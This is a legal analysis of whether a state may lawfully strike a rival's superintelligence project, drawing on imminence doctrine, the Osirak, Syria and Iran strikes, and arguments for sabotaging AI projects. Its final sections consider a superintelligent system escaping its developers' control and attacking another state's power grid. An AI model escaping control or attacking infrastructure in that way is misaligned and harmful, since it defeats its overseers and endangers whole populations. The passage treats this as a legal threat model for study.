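Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, gave the idea a more official form in 2012 in his principles on attacks by armed groups such as al-Qaeda. Under these principles, governments judging imminence should consider how immediate and how probable the attack is, whether it belongs to a continuing pattern, how much harm it would do, and whether it could be stopped later with less loss of life. Britain's attorney general, Jeremy Wright, adopted these factors in a speech in January 2017. Three months later his Australian counterpart, George Brandis, said that a state may act when an attacker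 is clearly committed to an armed attack and the victim would otherwise lose its last opportunity to defend itself. US Attorney General Eric Holder had already referred to "the relevant window of opportunity to act" in 2012.

Kevin Jon Heller replies in *The “Last Window of Opportunity” Test Is Not the Law* (Opinio Juris, 2025) that this is far too little support to change a customary rule. He counts three states in favour, or four with Israel, against the 120 of the Non-Aligned Movement. The comparison probably overstates how many governments hold the narrowest view, since a joint communiqué does not show what each member would say about a missile due to launch within the hour. The comparison is much better evidence against the last-window test, which stretches Article 51 further. Schmitt later accepted that the test is a reinterpretation of the law. He argues that states may reinterpret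 a vague rule in good faith in circumstances its drafters did not foresee, as he thinks states did after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

Heller also thinks the test is too flexible. When Schmitt rejected Russia's justification for invading Ukraine in 2022, he required an actual capability to attack. Writing about Iran in 2025, he was willing to count the likelihood that a state would acquire that capability in the near term. Heller asks whether "near-term" means a week, a month or a year. The answer matters a great deal for AI, because a rival's laboratory could remain close to acquiring such a capability for years.

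### The American doctrine of preemption and the UN panel's answer

The US National Security Strategy of 2002 went beyond Webster's formula. The George W. Bush administration argued that "the greater the threat, the greater is the risk of inaction", and that the United States would act first if necessary, even if it did not know when or where an attack would come. Schmitt reads this as adapting the old right to new weapons, but many other lawyers took it as a claim to use preventive force. The wording supports the second reading better, because it includes no condition that the enemy has decided to attack.

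In 2004 the UN panel considered threats that might be real but not imminent, such as a state acquiring the means to make nuclear weapons, allegedly with hostile intent. It advised states to take their evidence to the Security Council, which can authorise preventive action. If the Council refuses, the panel reasoned, there is by definition still time to try persuasion, negotiation, deterrence and containment, and then to reconsider military action. The panel warned that allowing one state to act alone on such fears would mean allowing every state to do so.

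That answer is unlikely to satisfy a government that has a veto-holding rival or believes its survival is at stake, as a later section discusses. But it is still an accurate statement of the law. Most international lawyers find a right to preventive force "legally untenable", according to the law professor Marko Milanovic, whose views Middle East Eye reported in 2025.

### Why an AI project is not an armed attack

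To justify its missile strike, A would have to show that B's project amounts to an armed attack, or at least an imminent one. It would face four obstacles in doing so.

Acquiring a dangerous capability is not in itself an armed attack. Even Schmitt, who gives governments more room than most scholars do, writes that no state may use force "solely because another State is about to acquire a threatening capability". Much of what A fears from a superintelligent model would not be an armed attack even if it happened. If B used the model to take over world markets, outnegotiate A's diplomats and win every scientific race, A might end up badly dominated without B ever using force. To justify force in self-defence, A would have to identify a more specific threat, such as a cyberattack that disables its nuclear forces or a fleet of drones that overwhelms its army.

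A does not know what B intends. The last-window test requires a commitment to attack, and an analysis of the Iran case on Völkerrechtsblog, a German website on international law, requires that a government have irrevocably decided to use the weapon once it acquires it. Israel could point to decades of statements by Iranian leaders about its destruction, but B has threatened no one. B's leaders may not yet have considered what they would do with superintelligence, so there may be no decision for A to discover. If A's real fear is that B will lose control of the system, B may have no hostile intent at all.

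B also breaks no rule by training its model. In the Nicaragua case, the Court held that international law limits a state's armaments only where the state has accepted the limit. In *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum* (2025), Lubin finds that the Charter, the law of armed conflict and international criminal law barely regulate how states develop weapons in peacetime, including military AI. He thinks this is a serious defect and wants new rules. Until states agree on them, A cannot treat B's training as a wrong. If B accepted a treaty ban on superintelligence, the training could become unlawful, but breaking the treaty would not in itself be an armed attack.

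Finally, the developer is a private company. Some states, including the United States, claim a right to use force against armed groups in a country that is unwilling or unable to stop them. Terranova, in *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies* (2023), expects states to apply this doctrine to groups that use AI as a weapon. She warns that it would fall hardest on poor countries that lack the means to stop such groups, and she would drop the word "unable". But even in its current form the doctrine depends on an armed attack by the group, and B's company has not attacked anyone. Bethlehem's factors fit the company badly for the same reason, because they let a government infer the next attack from a pattern of earlier ones.

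### A project six months from a decisive capability

Suppose A's intelligence services report on 1 January that B's company is six months from building a model that could disable A's nuclear forces through cyberattacks. Suppose also that the forecast is right, though A cannot know this, and that B later decides to attack. The table applies the three views to each stage, assuming that A has no peaceful way left to stop B.

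| Date and event | Only once an attack has begun | If an attack is imminent in time | Last-window test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January: A receives the forecast | No force | No force | No force: B has neither the capability nor a plan to attack |
| 1 April: B's defence ministry starts planning military uses | No force | No force | No force: planning is not a commitment |
| 1 June: the company is about to copy the model to hardened sites that A cannot bomb | No force | No force | No force on Schmitt's original test; on his looser version, only if B has already committed itself to attack |
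| 1 July: the model works as feared | No force | No force | No force: B has the capability but has not decided to attack |
| 1 September: B irrevocably decides to attack on 1 November, and A is about to lose its last chance to prevent it | No force | No force: the attack is two months away | Force allowed |
| 31 October: B's operators are hours from launching | No force | Force allowed | Force allowed |
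| 1 November: B launches the attack, which has not yet taken effect | Force allowed | Force allowed | Force allowed |

A military planner in A would care most about 1 June, when A loses its last chance to destroy the project from the air. None of the three views allows a strike then on the facts of the example. The last-window test doesn't allow one because it concerns the last chance to stop an attack, and A would be striking to stop an invention. Supporters of MAIM want states to threaten projects at this earlier stage, when sabotage could still work. Only a doctrine like the 2002 American one would allow a strike in June, and it might also allow one in January.

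A could reasonably object that the law permits force too late, since by September there may be nothing useful left to bomb. But A would still have other defences to try, such as disconnecting its nuclear command systems from networks or targeting the people and machines preparing the attack. Forecasts also slip, and if a report of "six months" were enough to justify force, A could bomb a project that was really three years away or would never have worked. Nobody could show afterwards that the strike had been a mistake.

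### Necessity and proportionality

In addition to the armed attack requirement, a state acting in self-defence must show that force was necessary and that it used no more than the defence required. Roscini describes necessity as the absence of any reasonable alternative, such as negotiation, sanctions or better cyber defences. The defender does not have to try every alternative first, but must reasonably expect that the untried ones would fail. Imminence matters here because a government usually has several alternatives six months before an attack but none when only minutes remain.

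*Through the Looking Glass, Again* (2026), an Articles of War essay prompted partly by the American killing of the Iranian general Qassim Soleimani in 2020, argues that lawyers should ask about necessity and stop arguing about imminence. This would make little difference to A, which could still offer B an inspection agreement or tighten controls on AI chips, and would have to explain why neither was worth trying.

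In *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity* (2022), Grimal and Pollard propose letting an AI system authorise early force if it calculates that acting sooner would cause less harm. In their example, a machine in 2021 judges a threat that may appear in 2029. They acknowledge that current law does not allow this, since it is almost impossible to call force a last resort against a threat that distant. The proposal would also require far more reliable predictions than any government has about a rival's AI research, let alone about what the rival's leaders will do with the results.

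Proportionality raises a different problem for A. Lawyers have understood it in two ways, the first of which compares the defender's force with the attack it answers. In *Oil Platforms*, the Court found that an American operation that destroyed two Iranian frigates, along with other vessels and aircraft, was out of proportion to the mining of one ship, which was badly damaged but did not sink and lost none of its crew. The second method, which Roscini reports most scholars prefer, compares the force with its defensive purpose and treats the amount of damage as evidence of whether the defender went beyond that purpose. Only the second method can work in A's case, because there has been no attack to compare the force with.

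Destroying one data centre would interrupt training, but it might not stop the attack that A fears. The company may have saved copies of the model elsewhere, its engineers would still know how to train another, and B could rent or requisition other computers. A strike might delay the project by only several months. A could reply that the delay is worthwhile if it uses the time to protect its nuclear forces, and defenders often gain time without permanently removing a threat. But A would need a plan for those months, because otherwise it would have killed several technicians just to postpone the danger, and probably made B more hostile.

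To make the result last, A would have to destroy B's other data centres, its chip factories and perhaps its power supply, and keep returning as B rebuilt them. In *Armed Activities*, the Court found that Uganda had gone too far by seizing airports and towns hundreds of kilometres from its border in answer to cross-border raids. A would be using far more force than Uganda did, in a long war against a country that has attacked nobody. Roscini also notes that a state may not use self-defence to punish or for broad deterrence. This rules out the top step of MAIM, hostilities against targets unrelated to AI, even for a state that had a right to defend itself.

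### When the struck state may reply with force

A's missile strike gives B the right to defend itself with force, and B's allies may help if it asks them to. Missiles that destroy a large building and kill several people are very probably an armed attack under the Court's test, and certainly one on the American view. Schmitt explains that there is generally no right of self-defence against lawful self-defence, but A's claim to have acted in self-defence fails on these facts even under his last-window test.

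B's right of self-defence also has limits. If A fires once, stops, and shows no sign of firing again, B has little left to defend against. Roscini writes that B could reply only within a reasonable time, and that a later reply would be a prohibited reprisal. If A has promised to strike again whenever B rebuilds, B can treat the missiles as part of a campaign and use force to prevent the next attack, for example by bombing the launch sites. Bombing one of A's AI data centres in return would be harder to justify because it would not stop A's missiles.

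Most lawyers regard armed reprisals as unlawful, but Dinstein considered them lawful if the aim was to deter further attacks and not merely to punish. *Missiles and Messages* (Opinio Juris, 2025) reports the argument that states retaliate so often that customary law may not forbid reprisals outright, although frequent violations do not by themselves repeal a rule.

In the malware case, A has very probably used force against B, but that force may fall short of an armed attack. Nobody was hurt, and the Tallinn experts split over whether even Stuxnet was grave enough to qualify. On the American view B may reply with force, but on the Court's view it probably may not unless the damage was exceptionally severe. B also has to find out who did it, which could take months. Lawyers allow some delay for this while an attack continues, but the longer B waits after the attack ends, the more its reply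 looks like a reprisal.

Repeated sabotage could change the answer. Articles of War's *Operation Rising Lion and the Self-Defense Condition of Immediacy* defends treating intermittent attacks as phases of a single attack. In *Oil Platforms*, the Court considered several incidents together but found that they still did not amount to an armed attack. If A wrecked B's cooling equipment every few months, B could argue that the series was an armed attack even if no single episode was, and that this attack was still under way. B has no comparable argument in the corruption case, because A has probably not used force at all.

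In the ultimatum case, B could also use the last-window test to justify striking A. A already has missiles, and its president has publicly promised to strike any project that crosses a certain line, which B's company is close to crossing. B could argue that A is committed to an armed attack and that B must destroy the missiles now or lose its chance. The argument is weak on necessity, since A has moved no forces and B can still negotiate, holding the company back while it does. But it fits Schmitt's three conditions better than A's case against the data centre does, because A has both the weapons and a declared plan to use them. If both governments accepted the test, A's threat to strike first could give B a reason to strike earlier.

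## How states reacted to strikes on nuclear facilities, from Osirak to Iran

No government has bombed a rival's AI project to stop it from building superintelligence. The closest precedents are attacks on nuclear facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran, where the attackers also feared what a rival would soon be able to do. Other governments' reactions to those attacks are the best evidence of whether the law has moved towards the last-window test, or further, towards allowing preventive force.

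An attack can change customary law only if other states accept the legal claim behind it. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice said that a state relying on a new exception to a rule may help change the rule if other states share its view in principle. A state that claims to act under an existing exception, such as self-defence, confirms the rule even if its claim is false. The International Law Commission accepts other states' silence as evidence of their legal view only when they were in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction.

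*Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force* (D'Alessandra 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, describes the ban on aggression as a peremptory norm. States cannot agree among themselves to set such a norm aside, so a new exception would need very wide acceptance.

### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, an unfinished research reactor near Baghdad that France had supplied. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Iraq was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and it accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Israel had not joined the treaty.

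Israel's ambassador, Yehuda Blum, told the Security Council that Iraq was working towards a bomb. According to the UN Security Council's *2288th Meeting* (1981), the record of the final debate, he asked why a country with so much oil needed a reactor like Osirak, and why it had insisted on weapons-grade fuel after being offered a safer kind. He also argued that the inspections were weak because inspectors came only three or four times a year, announced their visits and could see only what Iraq had declared. He thought it absurd to apply the *Caroline* formula after Hiroshima, and argued that self-defence had to expand as weapons became more destructive, because a small country might not survive a nuclear first strike.

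Blum quoted Humphrey Waldock, then president of the International Court of Justice, who had called it a travesty to make a state wait for a "first and perhaps fatal blow". An Iraqi delegate then read out the sentences Blum had skipped. Waldock had written that a threatened state must first take its case to the UN. It could strike only if the UN failed to act adequately and the attack became "manifestly imminent" under the strict *Caroline* doctrine.

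On 19 June 1981, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 487 (1981)*, condemning Israel's raid on Osirak as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter. The Council told Israel to refrain from any such attacks or threats in future and found that Iraq was entitled to redress. It imposed no sanctions, which Iraq's foreign minister blamed on the American veto power.

The delegates condemned Israel's raid on Osirak for different reasons, which affect how widely the precedent applies. Spain and Uganda argued that Article 51 requires an armed attack and that Iraq had not made one. Britain agreed, and its ambassador added that there was "no instant or overwhelming necessity for self-defense", as the UN Security Council's *2282nd Meeting* (1981) records. He was borrowing from the *Caroline* formula, which suggests that Britain might have accepted a strike against an imminent attack. Japan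 objected that Israel should have taken its suspicions to the IAEA.

The United States gave the narrowest reason. Ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick told the Council that Israel had violated the Charter because it "failed to exhaust peaceful means". Taken alone, her statement could allow a similar raid after negotiations had failed. Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”* (2026) quotes a broader American explanation, that Israel had no evidence Iraq was planning an attack and that military capacity alone cannot justify force. Kirkpatrick did not give the Council this explanation on the day of the vote. A lawyer defending a later strike would cite her speech rather than the broader explanation, which favors critics of such strikes.

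Ireland's ambassador, Noel Dorr, gave the fullest argument against Israel's strike, recorded in the UN Security Council's *2283rd Meeting* (1981). In his account, Israel assumed that Iraq would secretly build a bomb within three to five years and then use it, despite the consequences for itself and for Arabs living in and around Israel. From this Israel concluded that it could strike immediately. Dorr thought this went well beyond self-defence against an imminent attack and amounted to a "virtually unlimited concept of self-defense". He also pointed out that the same reasoning might allow Iraq to bomb Israel, which many people believed already had nuclear weapons. By his count, in at least three earlier cases since 1945 a state must have been strongly tempted to strike a rival about to acquire such weapons, but had held back each time.

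Resolution 487 is strong evidence that a state may not bomb a facility because it might produce a weapon in a few years. It is much weaker evidence against a right to strike when an attack is imminent, since several delegates argued as if such a right might exist. Iraq's good inspection record made the vote easier. The head of the IAEA told the Council that his inspectors had accounted for all of Iraq's nuclear material, and France, Britain and Ireland relied heavily on the agency's findings.

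### Syria, 2007

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Al-Kibar, in the Syrian desert. Syria complained that Israeli aircraft had entered its airspace and dropped munitions, but denied that the building was a nuclear reactor. Israel did not publicly admit the strike until 2018. Few governments commented, and the Security Council passed no resolution. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor that Syria should have declared.

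*Legal Position* (2026), by the Jerusalem Institute of Justice, an Israeli advocacy group, treats the strike as a "legal blueprint" for acting against a hidden nuclear programme. The Institute argues that the IAEA's finding later confirmed that the strike had enforced the law. Hiding a reactor breaches a duty to declare it, but that breach is not an armed attack.

Other governments' silence about Israel's strike on the Syrian reactor doesn't show whether they thought it was lawful. Israel had claimed no legal right for them to accept or reject, and Syria was concealing what the building was. Some governments may also have been glad that the reactor was gone, which would explain their silence without any change in their view of the law. The episode does suggest that an attacker can avoid most diplomatic criticism if it says nothing and its victim has something to hide.

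### Iran, June 2025

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities, military sites and commanders on 13 June 2025. On 22 June, American bombers and submarines struck nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. This time both attackers sent the Security Council a written legal justification.

Israel and the United States could cite more to justify their 2025 strikes on Iran than Israel could for its 1981 strike on Osirak. The day before Israel attacked Iran, the IAEA found that Iran had broken its duty to cooperate with inspectors over undeclared nuclear material. Iran had also fired missiles at Israel in April and October 2024, each time after Israeli attacks on Iranian officials or allies.

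In its letter, Israel claimed to be responding to "the threat of imminent Iranian attacks" and described the operation as the "last window of opportunity to prevent Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons". The second argument goes beyond even the last-window test, which concerns the last chance to stop an attack rather than the last chance to stop a state from getting a weapon. If other states had accepted that argument, they would have accepted much of what they rejected in 1981.

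Israel's second argument was that it was already in an armed conflict with Iran. Some international lawyers agree and think that this conflict gave Israel a right of self-defence. Even on that view, Israel had to show that its attack was necessary and proportionate, which was difficult because eight months had passed since Iran's last missile attack and Israel's operation was very large.

In its letter of 27 June, the United States said it had acted in collective self-defence, which means helping another state that has a right to defend itself. It argued that Iran had refused to negotiate in good faith and that peaceful measures were exhausted, the condition Kirkpatrick had set in 1981. It also stressed that it had attacked only the nuclear programme. But because the United States mainly claimed to be defending Israel, its case depended on whether Israel's attack was lawful.

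Many governments rejected these claims. Völkerrechtsblog's *Striking Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2025) is a petition with fifteen signatories, most of them academics and one a former Iranian envoy to the IAEA. It collects statements by three international organisations. The Non-Aligned Movement condemned Israel's attack as unprovoked. The 57 states of the Organization of Islamic Cooperation called it a flagrant violation of the Charter, and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, which includes China and Russia, called it a gross violation. The three memberships overlap, and Iran belongs to all of them, so adding them up would overstate how many states objected. All three statements came before the American strikes.

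When the Security Council discussed the American strikes on 22 June, Algeria, China, Iraq, Pakistan, Russia and Sierra Leone doubted or denied that they were lawful. Only Israel clearly supported them. Britain told the Council that Iran must not have a nuclear weapon and that the United States had acted to reduce that threat. It added that it had not taken part, but did not say whether the strikes were legal.

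### The 2026 war and the American legal case

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel began a much larger war against Iran, which the Americans named Operation Epic Fury. Their first attacks killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The United States said its aims included destroying Iran's missiles, missile factories and navy, and ensuring that Iran never got nuclear weapons. These broad aims make the war a less exact precedent than Osirak for bombing a single facility, but it produced the most detailed legal argument.

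The American ambassador set out a first version of the legal justification for the war with Iran in a United Nations document, *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026). He called the war "the latest stage in the ongoing international armed conflict" that the United States had described in June 2025. He claimed individual self-defence and collective self-defence of Israel, and listed hostile Iranian acts going back to the seizure of the American embassy in 1979.

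A longer defence followed on 21 April in the U.S. State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), a memorandum by the department's Legal Adviser, Reed Rubinstein. The department posted it on its website but did not send it to the media, according to The Algemeiner's *US Legal Adviser Says Iran War Justified by Tehran’s ‘Aggression’ Over Decades*. Rubinstein's argument has three steps:

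1. Iran attacked first. Rubinstein cites well over 100 attacks on Americans in Iraq and Syria between 2021 and 2024 by Iranian forces and allied militias, and the two missile attacks on Israel in 2024.
2. The conflict never ended. In his account, the ceasefire of June 2025 was only a pause for negotiations, during which all sides kept planning for more fighting.
3. A state in an ongoing conflict does not have to justify each new operation from the beginning. The United States therefore did not need to show in February that an Iranian attack was imminent, or to apply the tests of necessity and proportionality again. Rubinstein adds that it would have passed those two tests anyway.

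If this reasoning is right, a state that has once lawfully acted in self-defence could attack the same enemy again months later, without evidence of any new attack.

Rubinstein states that the United States "does not rely on a theory of imminence", but he argues that nuclear weapons should change what imminence means. He writes that governments should consider how destructive the weapons are, how the other state has behaved, what it has threatened, and whether there will be another chance to stop it. In a footnote, he argues that the last effective opportunity to prevent an Iranian nuclear attack would come "before it obtains a nuclear weapon and the ability to attack with it". Israel made a similar argument for its 1981 strike on Osirak, which the United States voted to condemn.

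In the memorandum, Rubinstein traces the 2026 war back to earlier Iranian attacks. He thereby accepts that self-defence depends on an armed attack, which supports the existing customary rule. In the footnote he proposes a looser rule for future cases, but the United States did not rely on that rule to justify the war, so the war would be hard to use as a precedent for preventive force.

### Why the ongoing-conflict argument is weak

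Rubinstein is right that a ceasefire doesn't always end a conflict, and that a state shouldn't lose its right of self-defence because it tried to negotiate. Rubinstein also writes that no party unilaterally declared an end to hostilities, but the Trump administration had announced that the 2025 war was over. Just Security quotes the president declaring its "Official END" and the State Department listing Iran and Israel among eight wars he had ended.

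A more basic objection is that he confuses the law on when states may use force with the law on how they must fight. He takes one of his tests for the end of a conflict from the International Committee of the Red Cross, which uses it to decide whether the laws protecting civilians and prisoners still apply. Those laws have a very low threshold, so that they protect people as early as possible. The capture of a single soldier can be enough to start an armed conflict. It would make little sense for the same small event to free a state from having to justify a later war.

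Russia's invasion of Ukraine shows why the two bodies of law have to be separate. Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026) points out that Russia still needed a lawful reason to invade in 2022, even though the two countries had been in an armed conflict since 2014. The article, whose author used to help the American government draft letters to the UN Security Council, also notes that the United States sent a new one in 2026, which suggests a new resort to force. Rubinstein replies that the United States has often reported operations within existing conflicts.

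Rubinstein's main authority is a 2016 speech by Brian Egan, one of his predecessors. Egan said that once a state has lawfully begun fighting an armed group, it does not have to show that an attack is imminent before each later operation against that group. Rubinstein applies this to conflicts between states, and to the requirements of necessity and proportionality as well as imminence. But the US administration Egan spoke for had accepted that necessity and proportionality continue to limit force during a conflict when the rights of other states are at stake.

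His first step is also incomplete, because he would have to show that Iran was legally responsible for the militias' attacks. Under the Nicaragua judgment, arming or supplying a group is not enough. He asserts that Iran directed or took part in some of the attacks, but he does not connect most of them to Iran in detail. Both Iranian missile attacks in 2024 followed Israeli attacks, so Iran would say that it was the one responding. Omani mediators also said shortly before the war that talks would continue the following week, which bears on whether force was necessary.

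### Political support and legal opinion

The table sets out how governments reacted to each attack. For 2026 it covers early reactions.

| Attack | Supported it | Treated it as unlawful | Avoided the legal question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel on Iraq, 1981 | No Council member | All 15 Council members | No Council member |
| Israel on Syria, 2007 | No government made a significant legal case for it | Syria protested at the violation of its airspace | Most governments |
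| Israel on Iran, June 2025 | United States | Iran, the Organization of Islamic Cooperation and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation; the Non-Aligned Movement condemned it as unprovoked | Britain |
| United States on Iran, June 2025 | Israel | Iran; Algeria, China, Iraq, Pakistan, Russia and Sierra Leone doubted or denied its legality | Britain |
| United States and Israel on Iran, 2026 | Canada and Australia, without a legal argument | Spain, and Britain at first, in restricting military cooperation | Britain, France and Germany in their joint statement |

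Canada and Australia came closest to endorsing the 2026 war. Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026) reports that on the first day, their prime ministers said in almost the same words that they supported the United States in acting to prevent Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. Neither statement mentioned self-defence, an armed attack or the UN Charter. Such statements are poor evidence of what a government thinks the law allows, because a government can welcome the result of an attack, or want to please a powerful ally, and still believe the attack was illegal.

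Britain, France and Germany said in a joint statement that they "did not participate in these strikes" and called for regional stability. Just Security suggests that they knew the strikes were unlawful but did not want to say so because European states depend on American military support against Russia. Spain, and at first Britain, restricted military cooperation with the United States to avoid complicity in a war they considered illegal, according to Just Security. Refusing help for legal reasons may be better evidence of a state's legal view than a carefully worded press statement.

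Western governments were much less outspoken about the strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026 than about the Osirak raid in 1981. After Osirak, Britain's ambassador made a point of denying that his government was privately relieved, and Ireland's ambassador explained his country's position in detail because he had heard similar suggestions. The silence of 2025 and 2026 also carries more legal weight than the silence over Syria, because the attackers had published their legal claims and other governments could have answered them. If the same governments stay silent after several more attacks, a future attacker could argue more plausibly that they have accepted a wider right of self-defence.

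So far that argument fails, because too many states objected in 2025 and most of those that kept quiet had obvious political reasons. The attackers and their supporters also did not agree on a new rule. Israel wrote of a last window of opportunity to act, the United States relied on an ongoing conflict, and Canada and Australia offered no legal theory. The reactions show that powerful states now face milder diplomatic consequences for such attacks, but not that the law permits them.

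### What legal scholars concluded

Most international lawyers who commented on the American justifications rejected them, according to D'Alessandra, and some called the 2026 war aggression. Just Security's collection on the war, *Operation Epic Fury*, includes a letter in which more than 100 experts warned that the strikes violated the Charter. Scholars' letters do not make law, and their signatories are self-selected, but specialists disagreed little.

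Schmitt had loosened his own last-window test when writing about Iran in 2025. Even so, shortly before the 2026 war, he, Tess Bridgeman and Ryan Goodman concluded that the United States had no lawful basis for attacking Iran. Just Security reports their conclusion and adds that it was not a close case.

The Jerusalem Institute of Justice defended the 2026 war on grounds that the State Department avoided. It argued that Iran could produce material for a bomb almost at once, so the last chance to stop it was passing and an attack was legally imminent. It cited Marco Roscini in support, although Roscini argues that states should interpret imminence very strictly. The Institute also treated two years of smaller attacks by Iran and its allies as a single armed attack. That argument is more promising because it relies on actual uses of force, but it requires proof that Iran was responsible for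 them.

The Institute also relied on the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, which mentioned every state's right to survival. The judges were deciding whether a state could ever lawfully use nuclear weapons, and could not reach a definite answer for an extreme case of self-defence in which the state's survival was at stake. They did not decide that a threat to survival allows a state to strike before an attack is imminent.

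### What these cases mean for strikes on AI projects

State A's missile strike on B's data centre resembles the Osirak raid more closely than the wars against Iran. In both cases, a state destroys one civilian research facility and calls the strike self-defence because the research might later produce a weapon. Dorr's objection applies almost unchanged. A expects superintelligence in about a year, sooner than the three to five years Israel gave for an Iraqi bomb. But A must also assume that B, which has threatened no one, would use the system to attack.

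Iran had promised by treaty not to build nuclear weapons and to let inspectors check. Its breach did not give Israel or the United States a right to use force, but it helped them present Iran as the state that had defied the rules. B has made no such promise about AI, so A would have to persuade other governments to tolerate an attack on research that is legal.

The lack of inspectors could hurt B too. In 1981 Iraq's defenders could cite an independent agency that had examined the reactor and found nothing wrong. B's government could give only its own assurances, which other states might find less convincing. A might also argue that it had fewer peaceful options, because no agency exists to investigate a suspicious AI project. That argument has limits, since A could still offer B an inspection agreement.

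A cannot use the State Department's main argument, because A and B are at peace and B has never attacked A. Rubinstein's footnote would not help much either, because he wrote about nuclear-armed missiles in the hands of a government that had declared its hostility. A would have to persuade other states to extend his reasoning to a general-purpose technology and a government that has made no threats.

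Real rivals might have a longer history of hostile acts. Spying would not count as the armed attack required for the argument, but destructive sabotage might, especially on the American view that any use of force is an armed attack. This is a problem for MAIM, which relies on threats of sabotage. If A wrecked B's cooling equipment, as in the malware case, and B discovered who did it, B could use Rubinstein's reasoning to claim that A had started an armed conflict that had not ended. B might then bomb A's facilities months later without showing that another attack was imminent. Most lawyers would reject B's claim, but the United States would find it awkward to do so.

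If A denies the sabotage and B keeps quiet to avoid embarrassment, the malware case will look more like the 2007 strike on Syria. Other governments may say nothing, and A may escape any penalty. In the corruption case, other governments would have nothing to react to, because even B does not know about the attack.

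## Superintelligence as an existential threat: the argument for force

State A cannot justify its missile strike under the ordinary rules of self-defence, and the precedents from Iraq and Iran don't help it much. Its lawyers might therefore argue that superintelligence is different because it threatens the existence of every other state. The argument runs as follows:

1. A superintelligence could destroy or subjugate other states.
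2. A particular project will soon create one.
3. A state may use force against whatever threatens its survival.
4. A threatened state may therefore attack the project.

Advocates of sabotage have published most parts of the argument for force. Hendrycks and Khoja expect powerful states to see a rival with sole control of superintelligence as an imminent threat to their existence, and they defend sabotage "in the name of self-preservation". In their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues cite Article 51 of the UN Charter and assert that "self-defense may require pre-emptive actions" to stop superintelligence.

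### Whether other states' survival is at stake

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could develop new weapons much faster than its rivals. It might even build missile defences good enough to undermine nuclear deterrence, and then dominate everyone else.

Delaney doubts that this would be easy. Governments can keep nuclear command systems off outside networks, and an attempt to disable a whole arsenal would probably miss some of it, leaving perhaps dozens of warheads for retaliation. An article in Lawfare concludes that if nuclear deterrence survives, the winner of the AI race will not "rule the world".

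Proponents of the argument also tend to confuse a state's survival with its power. Delaney counts China as almost totally disempowered if the Communist Party is ousted or if the country is no longer a great power. Either would be a disaster for China's present leaders, but China would still exist as a state. Britain and France lost their empires in the twentieth century and survived as states. Even if states had a right to use force to survive, it would not cover the loss of great-power status.

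Extinction would end every state. Scher and colleagues report that many experts see around a 10% chance of future AI advances causing human extinction, and they consider even that unacceptable. A 10% chance of killing eight billion people averages out to 800 million deaths, and the deaths of several technicians in the missile case look small by comparison. But the 10% covers all future AI development, and B's project accounts for only part of it. A would also have to count the risk that its strike starts a nuclear war.

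Destroying one project may not reduce the danger much either. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. To prevent extinction, A would have to stop every leading project, including any of its own. If A bombs B's data centre while its own companies keep pursuing superintelligence, other governments will reasonably conclude that A wants to build it first.

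The claim that a project will "soon" succeed is also hard to judge because estimates of the timing differ. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, most projections put months or years between the full automation of AI research and superintelligence, while one of their critics thinks it could take days or weeks. A has time to negotiate if it takes years, but if it takes days, A may have to strike before the automation begins, when it knows least about whether the project will work.

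### A hostile plan and an accident

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to consider sabotaging a rival's AI program whether the rival would keep control of a superintelligence or lose it. Which danger is real makes a large difference to a claim of self-defence, though it may not matter to a military planner.

If B means to dominate A, the danger at least resembles an expected attack. If A obtained B's orders to use the finished system to disable A's nuclear forces on a particular date, the two states would have an ordinary dispute about imminence. Without such evidence, A has only its distrust. Hendrycks and Khoja are surely right that American promises to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia, but distrust of a stronger rival is not evidence that it plans to attack. If it were, the Soviet Union could have claimed a right to bomb American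 nuclear weapons plants between 1945 and 1949, when only the United States had the bomb.

If A fears that B will lose control of its AI system, there may be no attacker, because B's leaders want the system to obey them. Many scholars think an armed attack requires intent, and in *Oil Platforms* the International Court of Justice considered whether Iran had specifically meant to harm American ships. A badly run nuclear power station near a border is a closer comparison than a missile base. The neighbouring state may fear a meltdown that would kill thousands of its people, and the operator may be breaking its safety duties, but the neighbour cannot bomb the station in self-defence because it faces no attack. A would do better to plead necessity, a separate excuse that a later section examines.

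An escaped AI system might itself carry out an attack. If it began shutting down A's power grid from computers in B, the harm to A would be real but hard to attribute to B, because nobody in B would be directing the system. Lawyers would probably compare it to an armed group operating from B's territory, although an AI system is not a group of people. Whether states may defend themselves against such groups is already a major debate in international law (O'Connell, Tams and Tladi, *Self-Defence against Non-State Actors*, 2019). On the view that they may, A could perhaps destroy the computers if B was unwilling or unable to shut them down, but that would not justify a strike a year earlier, while the company was training the model.

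A therefore has a weaker claim of self-defence against the danger that threatens the most people. That danger also gives B a strong reason to cooperate, because B's own citizens would die too, so A would have to explain why it could not persuade B to stop. B's leaders might not believe the warnings, but even a disastrous mistake about the risk is not an armed attack.

The test cases assume that B's government supports the project. The table adds a private laboratory that works without its support.

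| Danger | Who would be attacking A | When A might have a right of self-defence |
|---|---|---|
| B's government plans to use the system against A | B | When the attack is imminent or, on the looser view, when the facts meet the last-window test |
| A government-backed project loses control | Nobody, unless the system counts as an attacker | Possibly when the escaped system is attacking A and B cannot or will not stop it |
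| A private laboratory's owners plan to use the system against A | The laboratory | When its attack is imminent and B is unwilling or unable to stop it, if self-defence covers private attackers at all |
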